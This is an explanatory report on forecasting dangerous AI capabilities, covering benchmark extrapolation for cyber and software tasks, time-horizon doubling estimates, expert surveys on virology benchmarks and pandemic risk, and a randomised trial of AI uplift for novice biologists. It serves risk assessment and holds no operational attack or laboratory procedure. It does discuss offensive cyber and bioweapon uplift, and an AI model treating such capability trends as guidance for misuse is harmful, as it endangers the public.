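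Scores are hard to project partly because of how evaluations are marked. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that progress that looks sudden on one measure can be smooth on another. For example, suppose a hacking exercise has ten steps, and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole exercise rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who saw only the final marks would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

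Total scores are also easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. In 2024, Owen related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. This makes dangerous-capability evaluations harder to forecast, because they often contain few tasks. Each Cybench exercise is worth 2.5 percentage points, and some cyber tests consist of a single simulated network.

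Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, also in 2024, made better use of published results in their work on observational scaling laws. They put many models' benchmark scores into one table and looked for the weighted combination, called the first principal component, that best captured the differences between models. It explained about 80 per cent of the variation, which suggests that most benchmarks largely measure the same general ability. However, forecasters have to test a model from a new family on several benchmarks before they can place it on this scale. Sloth, a related method that Polo and colleagues published the same year, can make predictions for a new family once smaller models from that family are available. A developer could use either method on the larger version of a model it already has, but neither gives an outsider much help with a model that doesn't exist yet.

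### Six methods and a backtest

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the best score at a given date, whereas most earlier work had predicted average performance. They compared two inputs, release date and training compute, and three ways of predicting a benchmark score from either one. The first way fits an S-curve from the input directly to the score. The other two fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score. One uses the first principal component as the measure, and the other uses the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site that computes chess-style ratings from users' choices between two models' answers.

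The forecast keeps the same shape when a second step is added. If the rating is *c* × date + *d*, and the logit of the score is *e* × rating + *f*, then the logit is still a straight line in the date, with slope *c* × *e*. The second step lets the forecast use more data. Few models have ever held the record on Cybench, but a rating trend can use hundreds of thousands of user votes, and the researchers could fit the S-curve to every model they had tested, including the weak ones.

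The backtest used 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The models were sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the oldest group to predict scores in the second, then to the oldest two to predict the third, and finally to the oldest three to predict the fourth. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for record-setting models, in percentage points.

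| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted the scores of record-setting models well, but it was the worst predictor in a separate test on all the models, with an error of 14.6 points. This is probably because companies keep releasing small, cheap models, so a recent date is little help in predicting an ordinary model's score. For a record-setter, the date reflects both the growth in compute and the improvement in training methods.

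The differences between the routes may not mean much, because there were few record-setting models to test on and some test periods lasted only two months. None of the six benchmarks tested models as agents with tools, which was what the researchers wanted to forecast. They chose the route from date to rating to score, although it came second, because nearly every frontier model has a public rating, while many lack the benchmark results needed to calculate the principal component.

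### What they projected, and what happened

The researchers then ran 17 models on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, giving each a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and took results for RE-Bench from METR, the research non-profit that created it. Their low-elicitation forecast used only results from this simple set-up. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards, where people had put much more work into the tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up and 62.2 per cent in the best public one.

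| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | AI 2025 survey median | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | not attempted | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation curve and the survey respondents' forecasts had almost the same errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. The respondents were far closer on RE-Bench, but that comparison is unfair to the curve because it was extended from results that METR had obtained without much elicitation, while the final figure was the best that anyone had reported.

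The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, compared with an average error of 9.5 points for the same method in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved through more training on text, and OpenAI's o1 had just introduced models that reason at length before answering. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where several of the researchers worked, adds in its own summary, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), that some of them already thought the estimates too conservative.

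The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, possibly because the researchers set the ceiling for scores at 100 per cent. The models in Epoch AI's own runs had between them solved 87 per cent of the problems, so the forecast required one system to do as well as all of those models combined. For RE-Bench, where scores above 1 are possible, the researchers set the ceiling at 1.67 by averaging estimates of the best achievable result on each task. Epoch AI made a similar calculation and got 1.82.

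Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach given scores. With high elicitation, they expected models to reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 (95 per cent interval October 2025 to September 2027) and on Cybench around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029). They expected models to reach 1 on RE-Bench, the level of a human expert, around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033). The actual score passed 1 before the end of 2025, which is inside the interval but about a year earlier than the central estimate. The interval spans almost eight years, so it was likely to contain the result and is of little use for planning safeguards.

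All these intervals extend further after the central date than before it, because each date comes from dividing the remaining distance by an uncertain speed. Suppose a benchmark has 2.4 logits to go and progress is probably 2.4 logits a year, but could be 1.6 or 3.2. The central date is a year away. The faster speed would make it three months earlier, and the slower speed six months later.

### The Cybench miss in logits

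Logits make it possible to estimate how much of the survey's error on Cybench came from the outdated starting value. The median forecast was a rise from 35 to 62 per cent:

- logit(0.35) = −0.62
- logit(0.62) = 0.49
- forecast gain = 1.11

The result was 82 per cent, which has a logit of 1.52. The gain from 35 per cent was therefore 2.14, nearly twice the 1.11 that the median respondent expected. But the correct starting value was o1's 45 per cent, which has a logit of −0.20. Adding the forecast gain of 1.11 gives 0.91, or about 71 per cent. With the right starting value, the median might have been about 9 points higher, so the wrong one could explain roughly half the error in percentage points, or about two-fifths in logits.

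This calculation assumes that respondents estimated a gain over the starting value. Those who judged the difficulty of the exercises directly would have changed their answers less, and some may already have known o1's score. Even from 45 per cent, the true gain was 1.72, so the typical respondent also underestimated the speed of progress.

The high-elicitation curve seems to have gone wrong in a different way, by rising at about the right speed from too low a level. It gave 66 per cent for January 2026 and 90 per cent for December 2026, a gain of about 1.53 logits in 11 months, or 1.67 a year, close to the actual 1.72. The level was too low, probably because the researchers fitted the curve to their own simple runs as well as to the leaderboard results, so it passed below the best scores. Starting from o1's 45 per cent and adding a year of progress at the curve's speed gives 81 per cent,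 one percentage point from the actual result.

Starting from the latest record does not always make a forecast more accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, that record was o3's 71.7 per cent, and the curve's speed was about 1.8 logits a year. Starting there gives roughly 94 per cent, which is further from the actual 80.9 per cent than the original forecast was. A record may be partly due to luck or unusual effort, and a curve through all the results smooths this out. o3's score was also much nearer the point where SWE-bench Verified scores levelled off.

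### A doubling time that changed within months

A benchmark can't measure further progress once the best models score close to 100 per cent. Some researchers therefore measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR fits an S-curve to each model's results to predict its success rate from the logarithm of task length. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which it passes through 50 or 80 per cent. Horizons have no fixed upper limit, so researchers usually fit an exponential to them and report how long they take to double.

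The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied the method to its own cyber tasks, in which models have to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gave a doubling time of roughly eight months and called it an upper bound. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* disclosed that AISI's internal estimate in February had been 4.7 months, and reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

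Over a year, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/8), or 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. AISI's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. A year later, the best models would manage tasks of about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. The horizon would take more than three years to reach eight hours at the slower rate and nearly two years at the faster one. Yet in the spring of 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

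AISI described the change from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration, but some of it may come from differences in how the two figures were estimated. The estimates came only three months apart. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows to just a fifth longer than one that doubles every eight, so new models alone would have had to be far above the old line to change the slope that much. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* also goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7 months describes growth since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. How AISI timed the tasks seems to have changed too. The earlier chart relied on experts' guesses about how long each task would take a person, and by May AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks.

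The choice of period matters just as much in other groups' data. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that cyber horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. The period since 2024 is probably the better guide to the next year if reasoning models changed the pace, but it includes fewer models to fit a trend to.

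Estimates of how fast time horizons have grown recently agree fairly well. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a doubling time of about five months, based on work in June 2025 with five benchmarks, and AISI calculates 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Estimates of the horizons themselves differ much more. Peters put the 50 per cent horizon of the best models at six minutes, while AISI put it at over an hour by the middle of 2025. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at Peters' rate. Two forecasters who use different tasks, and different ways of running them, could therefore agree on the growth rate but disagree by well over a year about when models will manage a day-long attack.

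Forecasters can measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models instead of estimating their rate of progress. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well in June 2026 as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match the closed models of April 2026 between August and November. But the gap also changes. AISI had measured it at six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

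### Telling a break from noise

A forecaster needs to know how far new models' scores usually fall from the trend line fitted to earlier models. In May, AISI said it did not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

For a straight line fitted to *n* models, the standard error of a prediction at date *x*₀ is

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²),

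where *s* is the typical distance of the models from the line and *x̄* is their average date. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data, because a small error in the slope matters more the further the line goes.

In an invented series of eight record-setting models released two months apart, horizons typically differ from the trend by half a doubling, or about 40 per cent. The prediction for a model released four months after the last one has a standard error of 0.68 doublings. With so few models, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.45 standard errors each way, or 1.66 doublings. The forecaster could therefore call the new model's horizon surprisingly long only if it were more than three times the prediction, or more than four times for a model released ten months after the last one.

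Even then, a forecaster who checks every release will eventually see a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten new models falls outside its 95 per cent interval is 40 per cent. It would be safer to fix a rule in advance, such as requiring two record-setting models from different developers to exceed the interval. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did come from different companies, so luck in a single training run is an unlikely explanation.

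They took the same test, however, so any fault in it would affect both. AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but it doesn't test whether the estimate depends on the choice of tasks. A model that could solve only 80 per cent of all possible eight-hour cyber tasks would still have about a one in four chance (0.8⁶ = 0.26) of being able to solve all six in AISI's set. Near-perfect scores show that a model is above the old trend but not how far above, and the new slope depends on that distance.

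Forecasters also need time to tell a lasting change in growth rate from a single jump. If horizons jump fourfold and then either go back to doubling every 4.7 months or start doubling every three, the faster path will be only about 1.7 times higher six months later, which is well within the noise of the invented series. Forecasters would need about a year of further releases, or a less noisy test, to separate the two with any confidence.

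AISI's later evidence came from a different test, so forecasters can't simply add it to the earlier trend line. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, though a set-up error had given both more access to the network than AISI intended.

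These results are evidence against April's jump being a fluke, since OpenAI's next models were clearly stronger again. But they don't establish a new doubling time, because a single jump followed by growth at the old rate might also have produced a model that could solve Zero Energy by the autumn. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", which is weaker than saying it will continue.

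Curve fitting could not have predicted the Zero Energy result from earlier scores on the same test. A success rate of 0% or 100% has no finite logit, so those scores gave no slope to extrapolate. AISI had to rely on judgement, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

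## Asking experts and practised forecasters about test scores

The problem AISI had with Zero Energy comes up with any new test and any ability that nobody has measured yet. In these cases, forecasters can ask people who might know. In a structured survey, they ask everyone the same questions so that they can combine the answers and check them later.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run several large surveys of this kind. In one, the median respondent did not expect AI models to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched such a team in April 2025, probably within months of the survey.

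### How a survey works

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, its July 2025 study of AI and biological weapons. They came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of biological engineers, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these experts, 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The institute also invited 22 superforecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Predicting a model's score on a virology test requires knowledge of both virology and AI progress, and most of the participants probably knew more about one than the other.

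Respondents also need to know what the test contains, how well people do on it, and how well the best model does now. They rely heavily on any figure they are given, as Cotra did with the outdated revenue total in the AI 2025 survey. The organisers may have no figure to give for a new test.

Each respondent then gives a central estimate, often with a range, and the organisers usually report the median. Their charts may also show an easily misread interval around the median. In the institute's biorisk charts, this is a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median, which shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts. For 46 answers sorted from lowest to highest, such an interval runs from roughly the 17th to the 30th. The 16 lowest and 16 highest answers fall outside it, so the interval can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely.

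The method of combining answers matters most for small probabilities. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent. The median is 0.3 per cent, the mean is 2.3 per cent, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is 0.43 per cent. The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's answer, but the median would be the same if she had said 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

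Averaging forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If every forecaster's date is *b* years too late, plus an independent error with standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* forecasts has a root-mean-square error of √(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*). With *b* and *σ* both at five years, a single forecaster is typically off by 7.1 years and the average of 25 forecasters by 5.1; adding more forecasters would never bring the error below five.

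Organisers can also ask conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. This is how they connect a test score to the harm people are worried about. One person's answers to such questions have to fit together:

P(harm) = P(result) × P(harm if result) + P(no result) × P(harm if no result).

Some questions have no factual answer to check against, so organisers ask respondents to predict other people's judgements. Readers can mistake these predictions for the respondents' own views. The institute made an error in framing one such question for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute later revised its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

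### The virology test and the team of virologists

The test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio built to measure the practical knowledge that virologists pick up from colleagues rather than textbooks. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

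The virologists, who were tested on questions in their stated areas of expertise, averaged 22.1 per cent, about half of o3's 43.8 per cent. o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions they had answered. According to SecureBio, the human scores are low because each correct answer represents the consensus of several virologists, and one virologist working alone often misses it.

In a real laboratory, a virologist whose experiment failed would ask colleagues for advice, so a team is a more demanding comparison than an individual. The institute asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists.

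The survey came before anyone had measured how well a team would do on the test. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran the team comparison because the experts had said that matching a top team would raise the risk of an epidemic. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure a group of experts' performance on the test, so most respondents had probably answered by early 2025. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3, as of April 2025, already matched the best team.

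The team comparison was one of 13 capability scenarios in the study. Most experts expected models to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have probably reached another of these capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

These early results make the forecasters look worse than a full scoring might. If someone predicts that a capability will arrive in 2032, its arrival in any earlier year shows that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2032 has passed. The first results from any set of date forecasts will therefore make the predicted dates look too late. When the institute published, 11 of the 13 scenarios were still unresolved. A median date after 2030 is also compatible with some chance of a much earlier one. Even so, an error of more than five years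 is large for a forecast only months old.

### Why the forecast was so late

Respondents probably could not look up models' scores on the test. SecureBio's public account of the scores includes o3's, so it must have come out after the survey. The earlier scores would have helped respondents a great deal, because models already came close to having the capability. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had beaten the median virologist, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 per cent, better than three-quarters of the virologists.

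On the logit scale, Claude's 33.6 per cent is −0.68 and o3's 43.8 per cent is −0.25, a gap of 0.43 logits that models closed in about half a year. Suppose a respondent had known Claude's score and that the best team would score about as high as o3. To expect a match only at the start of 2031, she would have had to assume progress of 0.07 logits a year, about a twelfth of the actual rate. Hardly anyone with both numbers would have given a date in the 2030s.

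But nobody had tested a team yet, so respondents had to guess how good the virologists were as well as how fast the models would improve. Suppose a respondent expected the best team to score 80 per cent, a logit of 1.39. Models have improved more slowly since o3. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, which was higher than any model SecureBio had tested before but only 0.33 logits above o3. At that rate, models would reach 80 per cent in about spring 2030. That respondent could therefore have forecast the models' progress almost correctly while badly misjudging the virologists.

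We can only guess whether real respondents thought this way, but the mistake would have been easy to make. SecureBio recruited the virologists itself and was still surprised by how often they missed the consensus answer. If the organisers had asked when a model would first score 45 per cent, respondents would have had to predict only the models' progress. The organisers could also have tested the teams first and told respondents the result.

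Another possible explanation is that the experts judged AI by older models, or had little experience of using it. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took its test whether they used language models in their work, and all said no. Almost all thought that a model as good as they were on such problems would make them much more productive, although models were already that good. This evidence is only indirect, because these virologists were not the institute's respondents. The explanation also doesn't account for the similarly late dates given by the superforecasters, who did not work in laboratories. The missing scores are probably the better explanation, because both groups lacked them.

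Future surveys can avoid part of this problem by giving respondents a current starting value. SecureBio now publishes all its model scores on a public dashboard, described in *Introducing SecureBio's 'Trends in Biology' AI Benchmarks Dashboard*.

### What the miss means for the risk estimates

The experts' median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if a test in the first quarter of 2026 had shown that AI matched the top virology team. The institute reports similar results for the superforecasters.

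An expert who gave both median answers, a 0.3 per cent risk overall and a 1.5 per cent risk if a model matched the team, must have thought a match at most 20 per cent likely. At 20 per cent, the risk from a match already accounts for the whole 0.3 per cent, which leaves no risk if there is no match. Once she learns that a model has matched the team, she has to either raise her overall estimate towards 1.5 per cent or decide that the match means less than she thought when she gave that figure. The two medians may have come from different experts, but the group as a whole faces much the same choice.

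The main reason to accept the higher estimate is that the experts gave it before they knew the result. Anyone who lowers it afterwards may just be explaining away bad news, which a prior forecast should guard against.

However, the match probably means less than the experts supposed. They may have pictured a model that got nearly everything right, but o3 answered fewer than half the questions correctly. SecureBio also points out that the test covers standard laboratory methods and does not measure how hazardous a model is. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, call it "an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

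The condition was also evidence about AI in general. Someone who expected the match in the 2030s would take a match in early 2026 as a sign that AI was improving very fast at everything, including tasks more dangerous than troubleshooting. Part of the increase from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent may reflect those other abilities. An expert revising her estimate would need to check whether AI had gained them too, instead of treating one test score as evidence for all of them.

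Safeguards could change the estimate as much as the test result did. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent. This fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get around a model's refusals) and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. How well the 1.5 per cent applies today therefore depends on which protections the experts had in mind and which have been introduced since.

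*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent if AI helped an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of attack planning. This condition is much closer to real uplift than a score on a question set. The sixfold rise is similar to the institute's fivefold one, but gives it only limited support because both depend heavily on expert judgement. The report also describes all its forecasts as highly uncertain.

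The outcome in 2028 will barely help show which estimate was better. The chance of no such epidemic that year is 99.7 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent, and still 98.5 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. Although people can check the test-score forecast within a few years, they may never be able to check the risk estimate that made the score seem important.

### The 2022 tournament

One way round this would be to trust the risk estimates of people who do well on questions that can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between accuracy and risk estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts from June to October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.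 The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

The participants had also underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
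| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four are general tests of knowledge, reading or mathematics, and none measures a dangerous capability. The forecasts of their scores show how these groups judged the speed of AI progress, and any forecast about a virology or hacking test also requires that judgement.

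The averages are low, but they should be compared with about 50 per cent rather than 100. For a numerical score, the natural probability to report is the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one. A forecaster who judged her own uncertainty perfectly would give this about 50 per cent on average, because results would land in the upper half of her range as often as the lower. If the institute calculated its figures this way, the experts moderately underestimated the three benchmark scores, and the superforecasters greatly underestimated them. Four results from the same few years of AI progress are too few to measure the bias precisely.

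The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Shifting every technology forecast a few years earlier or later would therefore have made some of them worse.

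Experts and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy across all the resolved questions, though the experts did better on the AI questions. Superforecasters predicted the results of a later trial, which tested whether AI helps people with laboratory work, more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts did. An organiser who wants a forecast of a biology test has little reason to ask only one group.

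Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right group did. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. But even the median did not clearly beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The algorithm had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Still, where earlier scores exist, organisers should compare their respondents' median with an extended trend before relying on the median.

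### Newer panels, and AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys include more questions about the effects of AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a LEAP survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, on cybercrime losses, large-scale harm and government restrictions on AI models. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly to 2030, and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. These forecasts are useful for judging how much cyber capability matters, but a developer can't use them to work out when a model will pass a particular hacking test, because each forecast assumes a given rate of AI progress.

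The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, collects expert predictions about which AI capabilities in biology will emerge over three years. Predictions of broad capabilities, like any other forecast, need precise wording before anyone can check them against a test.

AI models could also make the forecasts, and would be far cheaper to question every week than a panel of virologists. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models answered 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to have better Brier scores than the site's general crowd, but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. The questions covered world events in general, and the models are now more than a year old.

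Scientific progress is a closer comparison. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested six models on events after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79.2 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1 per cent of the time when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date. None of the six models scored above 52.6 per cent on these date questions, and answering "no" to all of them would have scored 57 per cent.

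All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for GPT-4o. This resembles the human error on the virology test, but some of it may come from how the researchers chose the events. Every event had happened by March 2026, so the set leaves out advances that seemed just as likely in 2024 but still haven't happened. A model's dates for those advances might have been too early. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's dates would therefore be somewhat late on average for the events in this set.

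The selection of events is a weaker explanation for the poor yes-or-no answers, because the researchers included altered versions of the advances for which the right answer was "no". The models could recognise a plausible route to a result but couldn't tell whether anyone would achieve it in time. This suggests they may also struggle to predict when a model will first reach a given test score, although a benchmark with earlier scores would give them a trend to extend, which most of these scientific questions did not.

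## Predicting trials with human participants

Unlike a test score, the result of a trial with human participants depends on what people do with the model as well as on the model itself. Forecasters also have few earlier trials from which to extend a trend. In 2025 the research non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, and gave half of them access to the best AI models then available. The models did not significantly increase the number who finished the work. Most of the 77 people who had forecast the result expected the models to help much more.

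### From a right answer to a finished task

In a question set, an expert has already put the problem into words, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, understand the answer, carry it out by hand, and often try again. Suppose a novice asks the right question 80 per cent of the time, the model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the novice then understands the answer 80 per cent of the time and carries it out properly 70 per cent of the time. The chance that an attempt works is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 27 per cent. A much better model, right 90 per cent of the time, raises this to 40 per cent, and a perfect model raises it only to 45 per cent.

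Repeated attempts shrink the model's relative advantage further. If each attempt works 30 per cent of the time with a model and 20 per cent without, the model makes success on a single attempt 1.5 times as likely. After five attempts, 83 per cent of people with a model and 67 per cent of people without one have succeeded, a ratio of only 1.24. A trial with a long deadline may therefore find a small effect on how many people finish and a larger effect on how soon they finish.

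### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told participants what each task had to achieve but not how to do it, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who marked the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

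The main measure combined three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. When deciding how many people to recruit, the organisers estimated success rates from pilot simulations. The table compares those estimates with the results for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Planned for, internet only | Planned for, with models | Result, internet only | Result, with models |
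|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Joining DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The organisers predicted almost correctly how many people would grow cells without a model. Their predictions for the other two tasks were badly wrong, most of all for joining DNA, the task where they had expected models to help most.

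Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks would also have misled a forecaster, but in the opposite direction. For the internet group, 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 gives about 1 per cent, or one person in 76. Five people finished all three tasks, because someone who succeeds at one is more likely to succeed at the others.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial (the other two were handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA). They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but other results also suggest that models helped. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. It also grew cells successfully about six days sooner and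 in fewer attempts, as one would expect if repetition lets the other group catch up.

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image, which is often the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. The participants who used models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

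It is hard to know whether the trial understates or overstates the risk of real misuse. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, argued in a post for METR (2026) that trials like this could underestimate a model's real-world usefulness, because many people are slow to learn how to use one and outsiders may need months to build good tools around it. But the trial was also easier than real misuse, because the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and never asked anyone to join the separate tasks into one project.

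### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of trial participants would complete all three core tasks. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
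|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were by far the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would finish without a model. Their median forecast was 30 per cent, more than four times the actual share. With a model, their median was 40 per cent, or 1.33 times as many, which is close to the 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35) that Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimated for completing all three tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The institute took each median separately, so few virologists may have expected a ratio of 1.33. Still, the virologists seem to have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, rather than overrated AI.

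The ranking of the forecaster groups is also uncertain. None of the differences the institute tested was significant at the 5 per cent level. The closest was between the virologists' forecasts for the trial group with models and everyone else's (p = 0.065). When the institute repeatedly resampled the respondents at random, the groups kept the same order in more than 75 per cent of the samples, so there is a fair chance that other virologists and superforecasters would have ranked differently.

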